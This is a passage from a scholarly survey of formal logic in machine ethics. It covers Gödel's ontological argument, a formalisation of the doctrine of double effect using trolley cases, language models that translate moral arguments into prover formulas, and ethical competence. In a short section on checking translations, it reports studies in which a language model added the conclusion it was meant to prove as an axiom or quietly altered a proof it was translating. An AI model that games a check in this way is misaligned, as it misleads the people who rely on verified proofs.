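The tools discovered only part of this result. Sledgehammer proved the contradiction for models with up to seven worlds, but both it and Nitpick ran out of time on larger models, and Parent proved the general result by hand. The tools were fast on simpler questions. Isabelle verified a separate file of 82 problems on system E and its extensions in 1 minute 50 seconds on an Apple M1 computer. Nitpick took 15 seconds of that time to find 40 models and countermodels. The refutations were easier to understand than the proofs because Nitpick describes each model in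 full, whereas Sledgehammer usually lists only the facts that a proof uses.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Checking a proof establishes that its conclusion follows from its premises, and sometimes also shows that the premises cannot all be true. The prover Leo-II did this in 2013 for Gödel's argument for the existence of God. Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily entails all of that thing's properties, but he did not require the thing to have the essence. An impossible property, such as being different from oneself, therefore counts as an essence of everything. His other axioms imply that there could be something whose essences, including this one, all necessarily have instances, so something could be different from itself. Requiring a thing to have its own essence removes this contradiction.

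Gödel's mistake had an obvious fix, but the contradiction in the mere addition argument does not. Quality, Addition, Equality and the transitivity of "at least as good as" cannot all be true, and logic alone does not determine which to reject. Total utilitarians reject Quality, Temkin rejects transitivity, and people who think that adding unequal lives can make a population worse reject Addition.

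Gewirth's premises are consistent, but a user can test them further by deleting the assumption that Anna acts, or replacing freedom and well-being with their absence, and seeing whether the proof still works. Both changes reveal the fault in the "seek the good" premise, which the checks for validity and consistency did not reveal. Even after the repair, the premises linking Anna's good to other people's duties need a philosophical defence. Anyone who finds Gewirth's conclusion less plausible than its premises can use the same valid proof as a reason to reject one of them.

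## Intention: the doctrine of double effect

Gewirth's argument starts from the fact that people act for purposes, but most acts also have effects that nobody intends. Suppose one pilot bombs an arms factory, knowing that this will kill civilians nearby, while another bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. Many people think that only the first pilot could be justified, even if both kill the same number. The doctrine of double effect tries to explain this judgement. It holds that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of something good, even though causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong.

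The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. A version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949 has four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the harm.
3. The harm is not the means to the good effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the harm.

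An act must meet all four conditions, so calling a harm a side effect is not enough to excuse it. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, by the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They did not aim to kill anyone, but earning a living does not justify causing deaths.

### Two trolley cases

Foot's article also contains the runaway tram case that the "trolley problems" come from. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) use two versions in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. In both, a trolley is heading for two people who cannot get out of the way.

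- **Switch:** someone can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person.
- **Push:** someone can push one person in front of the trolley, which will stop it and kill that person.

Each act saves two people and kills one. In Switch, the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty, so the death is a side effect. In Push, the plan works only if the person is on the track. The doctrine therefore permits switching and forbids pushing, and people in experiments tend to agree.

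That agreement is only weak evidence for the doctrine, because other principles can explain similar pairs of cases. Foot herself came to prefer the principle that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them. A tram driver who must hit either five people or one will injure someone either way, so he can only choose the smaller injury. A judge who frames an innocent man to stop a deadly riot breaks the stronger duty, because he injures one person to help others.

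### Why intention and belief are hard for logic

When Anna goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled, she may know that it will hurt without intending the pain. This distinction is difficult to express with possible worlds. If "Anna intends p" means that p is true in every world where her intentions succeed, and she feels pain in all those worlds, then she intends the pain. Every harm that was certain to follow from a successful plan would count as intended, as it does in Olson's logic of willing.

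Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that people can intend something without intending even what they know to be equivalent to it. In one of their examples, a monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies. A citizen knows that she pays her taxes if and only if the monarch spends them on ceremonies, but she intends only to pay. In another, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. He intends to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth, but not a 50% chance of losing them. They explain both cases by what the person controls. The citizen controls whether she pays but not what the monarch does, and the patient controls the reduction in risk but not the risk that remains. The tax example is more convincing because paying and spending are different events, whereas the patient's case arguably involves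 two descriptions of the same odds.

Belief and knowledge cause a related problem. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary first-order predicate, one could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the assumption.

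### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord work in the deontic cognitive event calculus, a typed first-order logic with added operators for mental states and obligation. It uses the event calculus to describe how actions start and end *fluents*, states that can change over time, such as being on a track.

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Holds(f, t) | fluent f holds at time t |
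| happens(action(a, α), t) | agent a does an act of type α at t |
| B(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | a knows at t that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | at t, a ought to see to χ if φ is the case |

In the calculus, inference rules rather than possible worlds give the operators their meaning. One rule lets a user infer φ from K(a, t, φ). Another makes agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept as an idealisation. A third connects obligation with intention: if an agent believes that φ, and correctly believes that it ought to see to χ if φ is the case, then it intends χ.

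Their program, ShadowProver, searches for proofs by a method called shadowing. It replaces each formula that begins with a mental or deontic operator with a new, unstructured symbol and passes the result to an ordinary first-order prover. "The detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" becomes a single symbol, so the prover cannot substitute "Moe" inside it. If the prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the rules for the operators, adds whatever follows and tries again. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes the algorithm for a small part of the calculus and leaves the proof that it is sound and complete to later work.

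### The formal clauses

The formal doctrine uses a set Γ of background axioms, a function μ that gives each fluent a utility at each time, a threshold γ and a time horizon H. An act by agent a at time t must meet these conditions:

- **F1:** Γ does not prove that the act is forbidden.
- **F2:** the total utility of the fluents that the act starts, minus that of the fluents it ends, summed over every moment from t + 1 to H, is greater than γ.
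- **F3a:** Γ proves that a intends at least one good effect.
- **F3b:** Γ does not prove that a intends any bad effect.
- **F4:** no bad effect is a means to a good one.

The test for whether an effect f is a means to a later effect g deletes from Γ every formula that contains anything named in f. If the remaining formulas prove that g does not happen, f is a means to g. For example, a stone flying at a window is a means to breaking it, because without the stone the window stays whole. The printed formulas contain two slips that are easy to correct from the accompanying text. F1 has an extra "not", so it accepts forbidden acts, and the test for means keeps the formulas it should delete.

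In the simulations, each death has a utility of −1, everything else has 0, and γ is 0.5. Γ also includes an obligation to save the two people, from which the prover derives the intention to save them.

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate events without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate events with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
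| Verdict | permitted | forbidden |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together. These times show that the method is practical for a world with one trolley and a few people, described by hand.

The two cases differ only in F4, which concerns causes. F3b holds even in Push, since no rule lets the prover infer that an agent who intends an end also intends the chosen means. The difference between the verdicts therefore does not depend on the intention operator. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also discuss Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which allows a harm to be causally useful if the agent does not intend the harm. Dropping F4 to obtain this doctrine would permit the push.

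F3b does matter when two agents do the same thing for different reasons. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other car complies with the doctrine.

*Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalises a fifth condition, that the agent would rather be in a situation where it did not have to act this way. The formalisation has two parts, which took about 0.8 and 8.4 seconds to prove. The paper's rule makes "if φ had been true, ψ would have been" provable when *some* part of the premises Γ is consistent with φ and, together with φ, proves ψ. This requirement is too easy to satisfy. Suppose Γ contains three facts: John did not see a doctor, he is sick, and if he saw a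 doctor he is not sick. One can then prove both that he would not be sick if he had seen a doctor, using only the third fact, and that he would be, using only the second.

### Inference rules or possible worlds

The calculus has so few rules for intention that it doesn't imply that an agent intends the pain of a filling or the monarch's ceremonies. But it also leaves out inferences that seem right. For example, it has no rule that someone who intends φ and intends ψ also intends both together. Khaitovich and Özgün think such a person should intend both together, although they acknowledge that philosophers dispute this.

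A user can add a rule, but without models it is hard to foresee its effects. For example, one rule in the 2017 article on counterfactuals states that if an agent intends something, the agent later perceives it to be so. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that this leaves out agents who fail to carry out their intentions. The rule causes a worse problem in the trolley cases, because in the calculus perceiving something implies knowing it, and knowing it implies that it is true. One could therefore prove from the obligation to save the two people that they survive even if nobody touches the switch, which contradicts the simulation. The original version of the rule covers only intended actions and avoids this particular result.

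An HOL embedding defines each operator by its truth condition, so Nitpick can look for a model of the whole theory. This would also help with F1 and F3b, which require that something *not* be provable. ShadowProver can only search for a proof and give up, whereas a finite countermodel, if one exists, would show that there is no proof. Benzmüller and colleagues add that writing a specialised prover is tedious and requires expertise, while embeddings benefit from every improvement in the existing HOL provers.

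HOL can also generalise over situations. A requirement that a machine comply with the doctrine in *every* situation has to quantify over formulas. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that their version of the calculus does not allow this. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) describes a later version with the rules of second-order logic, which adds quantifiers over properties.

A shallow embedding cannot distinguish propositions that are true in the same worlds. If the monarch spends the taxes on ceremonies in every world of the model, the citizen who intends to pay them also intends the ceremonies. One possible remedy comes from Khaitovich and Özgün's own logic, which adds a decision problem, the question of what to do. People intend only propositions whose subject matter belongs to that problem. In HOL, a user could represent each proposition as a pair of a function on worlds and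 a topic. This would make the operators more complicated, and someone would have to specify the topics.

### Who supplies the utilities and intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that a utility function already exists, and note that learning one can be very hard. Even in their simple simulation, whether switching satisfies F2 depends on how its effects are counted. The two deaths it prevents must count in its favor, although strictly it does not end them, since they have not yet happened. Otherwise its only effect with any utility is the death it causes, and it fails F2.

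The threshold is also a poor measure of proportion. An act that kills 100 people to save 101 has a net benefit of one life, which is above the threshold of 0.5. Raising γ does not solve this, because the sum counts each death again at every later moment. The same act can therefore pass any fixed threshold if the horizon is long enough.

Utilities do not determine intentions either. Winning a million dollars has high utility, but most people do not intend to win it, because they know it is out of their reach. Anyone applying the doctrine to a machine therefore needs information beyond its utilities about what it intends and what it treats as forbidden. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can verify a complete black box in this way, since asking it about its intentions means trusting its answer. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) instead defines intention using a causal model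 of the agent's beliefs, which separates the effects the agent acts to bring about from side effects. Applying this definition still requires finding out what the agent believes.

Writing the intentions in by hand creates a different problem. Joshua Knobe's psychological research suggests that people are more likely to call an effect intentional if they disapprove of it. For example, they may say that someone who diverts a trolley onto a worker to spare a rare flower intends the worker's death, but that someone who does so to save five people does not. If the modeller assigns intentions in this way, the formal clauses would return a moral judgement that the modeller had already made.

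### Redescribing the harm

Foot imagines explorers trapped in a flooding cave behind a large man stuck in its mouth. They blow him out with dynamite and say they wanted only to clear the exit, not to kill him. Foot thinks that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to say how close a harm must be to the means to count as part of the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that no clear solution has emerged. *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021) replies that critics have exaggerated the problem and that the doctrine needs no criterion of closeness.

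Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test gives a definite answer because it deletes the man and not just his death. Without him, there is nothing to blow out of the way, so the rescue cannot happen that way. Likewise, in Push, the test gives the same answer whether one describes the harm as the person's death or as the trolley hitting them. This approach resembles a proposal by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who thought the doctrine should concern harm that comes from deliberately involving people in one's plans.

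The test also forbids some acts that seem permissible. Suppose a drug makes a patient's hair fall out and later cures her. Deleting every formula about the patient removes the cure too, so her hair loss counts as a means to it and F4 forbids the treatment. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the definition is less intuitive when both effects involve the same object. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others also fails F4, though a later version of the doctrine exempts harms that the agent knows will fall only on itself.

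Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, found a similar problem in a different double-effect reasoner. Their smart home had to turn on the lights to evacuate people from a fire at night. In the model, "lights on" had a utility of −1, for the electricity, and "people are safe" had a utility of 10. Because people needed to see in order to leave, the lights were a harmful means to a good effect, and the reasoner forbade turning them on. Dennis and Fisher lean towards modelling the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. Their reasoner tests whether a harm is a means by deleting only that harm, and people could still see if the lights used no electricity, so the harm would no longer count as a means.

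This change is sensible for the smart home, but it would also permit the push if we treated the body on the track as neutral and the death as a further consequence. The trolley would still stop if the person survived.

| Harm | If one deletes only the harm | If one deletes everything named in it |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the person pushed | side effect | means |
| Electricity used by the lights | side effect | means |

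Neither test gives the answer most people would want in both rows. Redescribing the death can also change the stricter test's result. If a modeller replaces "this person is dead" with the fluent "one fatality", which names nobody, the test deletes the fatality but leaves the person on the track. The death then counts as a side effect, so F4 permits the push.

Dennis and Fisher recommend testing a reasoner on particular scenarios as well as confirming that it implements its theory correctly. For the smart home, they tried to verify that the reasoner would always evacuate people from a fire, day or night. Such a check can reveal that the harm was described badly, but only where people already agree on the right answer.

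## From ordinary language to formulas: language models with theorem provers

The smart home failed to light an escape route because of how its modellers had described the lights. Every formal treatment of a moral case depends on choices like this, because moral cases are described in words and must be translated into formulas, the only input a theorem prover accepts. Until recently, experts wrote these formulas by hand. Large language models can now write many of them, a task known as *autoformalisation*.

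A translation is faithful if the formula keeps the meaning of the sentence. We can't prove this the way we can prove an embedding faithful in Isabelle, because the original sentence is not formal. There may not even be a single right formula. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) gives the example of "positive", which some people use to include zero. Moral language is at least as flexible. "You should respect others' autonomy" could state an obligation without exceptions, an obligation under certain conditions, or a reason that other reasons can outweigh.

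### Writing, proving and revising

Many systems alternate between a language model and a theorem prover. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presents one for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one text follows from another. Its input is a premise, a hypothesis, and an explanation meant to connect them.

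1. The language model translates all the sentences into formulas.
2. Isabelle reports syntax errors, which the model corrects. The prover also checks for contradictions by trying to derive "False".
3. Sledgehammer searches for a proof of the hypothesis.
4. If it finds none, the model writes a proof in small steps, and Isabelle identifies the step that fails.
5. The model revises the explanation, often by adding a missing premise, and the loop starts again.

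In one example, the premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, the explanation is that they are at the park, and the hypothesis is that people are outside. The proof fails because nothing states that a park is outdoors, and the model can then add that fact. With DeepSeek-V3, the loop raised the share of valid explanations from 41% to 95% on 100 descriptions of everyday scenes, and from 7% to 73% on 100 science questions.

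In step 5 the model changes the argument as well as its translation. This is harmless when the missing premise is that parks are outdoors, but a proof does not show that an added premise is true. Quan and colleagues therefore included a check for formulas that generalise too far, such as "all animals are mammals". Without the check, DeepSeek-V3 reached valid explanations for 93% of the questions in a third dataset, up from 90%, but human reviewers found more wrong quantifiers, so such errors can be present even when the success rate is high.

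### Four logics and 103 cases

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, adapted this loop to moral reasoning. The original system always translated into first-order logic, but theirs lets the user choose among logics defined in HOL by the LogiKEy method. They compared first-order logic, SDL, Åqvist's system E and the Carmo–Jones logic.

The researchers assembled 103 cases, 47 of them about bioethics. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1 worked through every case in each logic, with up to three revisions. A run succeeded if it produced an explanation from which Isabelle could prove the hypothesis.

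| | First-order | SDL | System E | Carmo–Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: classical logic (5 cases) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o: common sense (10) | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o: default reasoning (17) | 12 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| GPT-4o: necessity and obligation (24) | 11 | 22 | 14 | 15 |
| GPT-4o: bioethics (47) | 6 | 36 | 18 | 39 |
| GPT-4o: all (103) | 41 | 80 | 53 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V1: all (103) | 44 | 79 | 62 | 63 |
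| Syntax errors, GPT-4o | 2.9% | 1.9% | 12.6% | 5.8% |
| Syntax errors, DeepSeek-V1 | 3.9% | 7.8% | 16.5% | 19.4% |

The best result, 77.67%, came from GPT-4o with SDL, the simplest of the three deontic logics. First-order logic did worst in ethics because it has no operator for obligation, so the model had to add even the rule that whatever is obligatory is permitted. SDL has this rule built in as axiom D, which helps explain its lead on questions about necessity and obligation. On the other 79 cases, GPT-4o succeeded in 62 with the Carmo–Jones logic and 58 with SDL. DeepSeek-V1 still did better with SDL on these cases, perhaps because it made so many syntax errors in the Carmo–Jones logic. The best logic for a system like this therefore depends partly on how well the model can write formulas in it.

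Developers have since replaced both models with much stronger ones, so the figures are a poor guide to what the loop could achieve now. They also count proofs rather than faithful translations. Some proofs may have been too easy because the SDL file defines truth as truth at every world and names no actual world. A fact entered in this form, such as a patient's fever, becomes obligatory, like the unlawful processing in the data protection example. The fever and the rule "It ought to be that if there is a fever, you treat it" then together imply that you ought to treat it, an inference that SDL does not normally allow.

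The experiment also made little use of HOL's expressive power. For SDL, the prompt required the model to represent each action by a single letter, so the formulas could not generalise over people, let alone moral properties.

### The confused patient

In one of the bioethics cases, a patient refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a high fever. The other premises are that you should respect others' autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The hypothesis is that you ought to give the treatment. According to the explanation, the refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but the patient's confusion undercuts that reason because a confused patient's refusal is not an autonomous decision, so only the reason to treat remains.

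None of the four logics has an operator for reasons, and the first proof failed in each. GPT-4o's first revision varied with the logic:

| Logic | Premise after revision, in substance |
|---|---|
| First-order | The refusal is normally a reason not to treat, unless the patient lacks mental competence. |
| System E | A refusal that is not autonomous is not a valid reason against treatment. |
| SDL | If the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treatment is undercut, you ought to treat. |
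| Carmo–Jones | If the refusal is not autonomous, the duty to promote wellbeing by treating takes precedence. |

Only the Carmo–Jones version led to a valid explanation. The model wrote the new premise as O(t/¬a), where t means that you give the treatment and a means that the refusal is autonomous. Since the refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to treat follows.

Farjami and colleagues regard this as a success because the model expressed reasons in a logic not designed for them. But the result is a weak moral argument. The new premise is that you ought to treat a patient whose refusal is not autonomous, and anyone who doubted the conclusion would also doubt this premise. One could delete the two principles about autonomy and wellbeing and still derive the obligation. Deleting premises in this way is a useful test of whether an argument assumes what it should prove.

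The premise is also too broad. Suppose the patient had refused the same treatment in writing while she was well. Her refusal during the fever is still not autonomous, so the formula still requires treatment, although many people would think her earlier decision should count. The loop could support the opposite verdict just as easily. Given the hypothesis that you ought *not* to treat, a model could add that even a confused refusal takes precedence over wellbeing, and Isabelle would accept the proof. Farjami and colleagues claim only that the cases show how such verdicts can be explained, not that the verdicts are right.

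### What a verified proof guarantees

If Isabelle accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the formal premises in the chosen logic, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Isabelle rejects a fallacious step, however fluent it is. But the premises may still be false, and the formulas may not mean what the original sentences meant.

Suppose a hospital may share a patient's records *only if* she consents. With s for sharing the records and c for her consent, the policy is

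Ps → c

If sharing is permitted, she has consented. A model that reads "only if" as "if" will instead write

c → Ps

Anna has consented, so the prover derives Ps, which means that the hospital may share her records. The proof is valid, but the policy made consent a necessary condition for sharing, not a sufficient one. A court might have forbidden sharing them even with her consent.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists reversed conditionals among the common errors, along with wrong quantifiers, dropped conditions and invented premises. The study tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in Lean, a proof assistant comparable to Isabelle. When a model wrote the formulas and the proof together, it usually reported that it could not decide, and the study found no evidence that it systematically distorted the problem to obtain a proof.

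The results changed when Kim and colleagues settled the formulas first and asked for the proof in a separate step. GPT-5 then added its own axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues excluded two of those runs because the problems were faulty, and in 59 of the remaining 105, GPT-5 had added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 rarely did this, but it mistranslated premises. In one single-pass run, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

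Translations by stronger models still need to be checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes how ChatGPT-6 (Astra Ultra) "translated" a wrong informal proof into a correct Lean proof. The theorem was true, but Lean had checked a different proof from the one the model was given.

### Catching errors of translation

Trying to derive "False" reveals contradictions, but it misses the hospital's reversed policy because that policy contradicts nothing. Comparing the axioms before and after the proof stage showed what GPT-5 had added, but it cannot detect a mistranslation that was there from the start.

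Translating the formula back into words is more promising. The formula c → Ps becomes "If she consents, the hospital may share her records", and a careful reader would notice that this differs from the policy's "only if". Quan and colleagues automated this comparison by scoring how similar the two sentences are, but a similarity score could easily miss the error, since the sentences share most of their words. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead matches each phrase with the part of the formula that expresses it, and states the interpretation and assumptions behind each match. Its benchmark has 460 items with 4,982 such matches. For the hospital's policy, someone would have to match "only if" with the arrow and its direction.

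*FaithformBench* (2026) uses the prover to check translations. If valid reasoning is translated into a formula whose negation is provable, the translation must be wrong. This works well in mathematics, where Lean can often settle whether a statement is true, but no prover can settle whether a basic moral principle is true. One can still test the formulas on cases with an agreed answer. For example, if a court has forbidden sharing and Anna consents, the reversed formula wrongly permits sharing.

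The revision loop can also introduce errors. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translations unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. One common cause was that a mistaken step would not compile, so the loop corrected it without notice. A system that checked a company's policies could hide a contradiction in the same way, even though finding contradictions would be much of its purpose.

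### Applying written rules

The confused patient's case requires moral judgement, but translation is also difficult when the rules are explicit. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks about US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. A model either answers directly or translates the rules and facts into a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, and running the program produces the answer.

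The table shows the best scores of eight general-purpose models on the hardest tasks. The first two rows give the percentage of correct answers. The others give macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights the two possible answers equally.

| Task | Best direct answer | Best with Prolog |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate tax owed | 41.2 | 44.4 |
| Calculate baggage fees | 37.8 | 90.8 |
| Decide whether a tax claim follows | 70.0 | 52.7 |
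| Decide an immigration appeal | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Answer a housing law question | 32.1 | 46.8 |

Translation helped greatly with baggage fees, where a program can do the arithmetic and the prompt included worked examples. It did worse than answering directly on two of the three yes-or-no tasks. Many errors came from programs that ran but gave the wrong answer, just as a valid proof can rest on a bad formula. The comparison is rough because each hard subset has only 28 to 80 tasks, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

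Even the benchmark's reference programs may contain mistranslations. Language models wrote them, and Dou and colleagues kept each program that ran and gave the known answer. People checked only a sample. On a yes-or-no question, a program can misstate the law and still give the right answer by luck.

### Testing a model's moral consistency

Researchers can also use formulas to test a language model's own moral views. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked whether models contradict themselves when the wording of a question changes. In one of their four scenarios, a woman with dementia asks every morning for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, three prompts suggested reasoning from duties, three from consequences and three from virtues. They put the resulting 36 prompts to three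 small open models and collected 108 answers. Gemini agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, and each answer was compared with the others in its group of three.

Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure represents seven of nine pairs from the dementia scenario with prompts about duty. Across all 108 pairs, their tables show 19 conflicts, or about 18%.

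Their first worked example is not a contradiction at all. One answer was that the moral correctness of the choice depends on motivations and consequences, and another was that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. The formulas were

M ↔ B

M ↔ O(W ∧ E)

Here M stands for moral correctness, B for the role of motivations and consequences, and O(W ∧ E) for an obligation to weigh honesty against harm and consider long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues object that these formulas make a fact equivalent to an obligation. But the formulas are consistent, since both are true if M, B and O(W ∧ E) are all true, and a model finder could have shown this immediately. The translation is also doubtful, because "depends on" does not mean "if and only if", and because M stands for the correctness of lying in one prompt and of telling the truth in the other. The reported rates are therefore weak evidence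 about how often the models contradict themselves.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used a language model to extract moral dilemmas from classic novels and write each one as a situation and two duties. A solver then checked whether a person in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of 185 dilemmas passed. They then trained a small model on these dilemmas, rewarding the arguments that the model itself judged best. The model became more consistent. On a separate set of ambiguous moral choices, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

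### Formal philosophy written with language models

Translation is much easier to check when both texts are formal. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) translates thirty Isabelle files about Gödel's argument for the existence of God, including Dana Scott's variant, into Lean. Benzmüller worked interactively with Anthropic's Claude, which helped to write the proofs. The results do not depend on Claude's reliability, because a program compared 548 statements with the originals and found every pair identical in structure, and Lean checked all the proofs.

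These checks do not show that the original Isabelle formulas express what Gödel meant, or that his premises are true. His 1970 axioms are inconsistent, so Lean would even accept a proof from them that God does not exist.

A correct HOL proof may also fail to be a proof in the intended modal logic. Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, explains that "every proposition" in HOL includes the proposition true at exactly one world, w. The modal language of Gödel's argument has no formula for that proposition, so a proof that relies on it may establish something the modal logic does not. The same can happen in any shallow embedding of a logic that quantifies over propositions or properties, so it matters for moral arguments about all of an agent's purposes.

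Benzmüller wrote a program to detect such proofs and conjectured that it could not miss one in a certain way. A reader, Björn Lindheim, used a group of Claude agents to find a counterexample, and Benzmüller corrected the program. Within days the agents had also answered several questions the article had left open, with proofs that Lean could check.

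## Ethical competence: what a reasoning machine would need

A proof that Isabelle or Lean accepts shows that a conclusion follows from a set of premises, but it does not show that the machine that found the proof is good at ethics, partly because people mean different things by "good at ethics". *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that nobody can tell whether AI could improve people morally without first working out what moral competence is.

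"Ethical competence" can mean at least four things. Colleagues who call a nurse ethically competent may mean that her decisions are usually right (*reliability*). They may mean that she bases her decisions on the considerations that make them right (*responsiveness to reasons*), or that she also understands why those considerations matter (*understanding*). Or they may mean that she answers for what she does and deserves praise or blame for it (*responsibility*).

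Reliability, responsiveness to moral reasons, understanding and responsibility can each occur without the others. A trainee who copies a nurse's every decision is reliable without responding to the reasons himself. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines someone who weighs moral reasons by following a rulebook but does not understand them. A good adviser may fully understand a decision for which somebody else is responsible.

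### A fact that no predicate represents

Suppose a hospital uses a theorem prover to decide who may learn where a patient is. One of its norms is

∀x∀y(Consents x y → MayTell x y)

Under a hospital's policy, the hospital may tell y where patient x is if x has consented to y knowing. Clara has signed a form that names her husband, David. When he telephones, the prover derives that the hospital may tell him where she is. Ben, a clerk applying the same policy, reaches the same verdict by the same steps. Then a nurse mentions that Clara, who has bruises on her wrists, keeps asking whether David can find out which ward she is on.

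Ben stops because he can see that Clara might have signed out of fear, though he may never have thought about such a case before. The prover's language has no symbol for fear, so nobody can enter what the nurse said. Adding the predicate Afraid would not be enough, because in classical logic a new premise never removes a conclusion that already follows. Someone would have to rewrite the norm or replace it with a defeasible rule that treats fear as an exception.

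Higher-order logic seems to offer a way out, since its variables also range over properties and relations that have no name. The norm could allow the hospital to tell y only if no relation between x and y counts against it:

∀x∀y((Consents x y ∧ ¬∃R(CountsAgainst R ∧ R x y)) → MayTell x y)

Being afraid of someone is a relation, so the quantifier covers it. But the prover now needs a premise stating that no such relation holds between Clara and David. If the hospital supplies a list of relevant relations and declares it complete, the list will omit fear and the prover will reach the wrong verdict again. If the hospital supplies no list, the prover can never show that telling anyone is permitted, which is safer for Clara but doesn't help a receptionist decide whom to tell.

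People fail in such cases too. Ben might be too busy to listen, or might not recognise fear when he sees it. But unlike the prover, he can respond to a consideration that nobody prepared him for. The prover may well be more reliable than Ben on questions its vocabulary can express, and its verdict does follow from a relevant reason, Clara's consent. But the prover bears no responsibility, either before or after the nurse speaks.

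Understanding is harder to assess. Semler uses a list of six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Suppose the hospital has now added a norm that it must not tell people whom the patient fears. The prover then has some of the abilities:

| Ability | The prover |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong | can check it, if it is a formal proof |
| Explain in one's own words why it is wrong | can show its proof but not rephrase it |
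| Infer from the reason that the act is wrong | yes |
| Do the same in a similar case | only if a norm covers that case |
| Give the reason, once told that the act is wrong | can list the premises of a proof, if it finds one |
| Do the same in a similar case | only if a norm covers that case |

The similar cases matter most. If Clara had signed while confused by a fever, Ben could see that her signature had much the same defect, whereas the prover would need another norm. A broader norm about *free* consent would cover both cases, but then someone would have to decide each time whether the consent was free.

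### Judging well without a derivation

People often know that something is wrong before they can say why. Paulina Sliwa, whose objection Semler discusses, thinks accounts like Hills's confuse moral understanding with the ability to articulate it. If she is right, Ben could understand that he should not tell David even if he could explain why only clumsily.

Responding to reasons does not seem to require explicit derivation either. Semler's test is whether the agent would have decided differently if the morally relevant facts had been different. Whatever went through his mind, Ben passes if he would have told David had there been no sign of fear.

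Derivation is not sufficient for ethical competence either. A prover can derive a verdict from a cruel norm or a mistranslated policy as easily as from a kind norm. Even when the verdict is right, the proof may not use the considerations that make it right. In the earlier case of the confused patient, the proof would have succeeded without the principles about autonomy and wellbeing.

A derivation provides evidence. Ben's manager can ask him why he refused, but he may give a reason he made up afterwards. A formal proof lists premises that are enough for its conclusion. This makes a machine's verdict easier to check, though the machine may still be a poor judge.

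### Acting for the right reasons

Some philosophers think that machines would lack something important even if their verdicts were as good as ours. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue this about autonomous weapons, in an argument that Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, summarises and rejects. With its assumptions spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

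1. Whoever decides whether a person lives or dies should decide for the right reasons.
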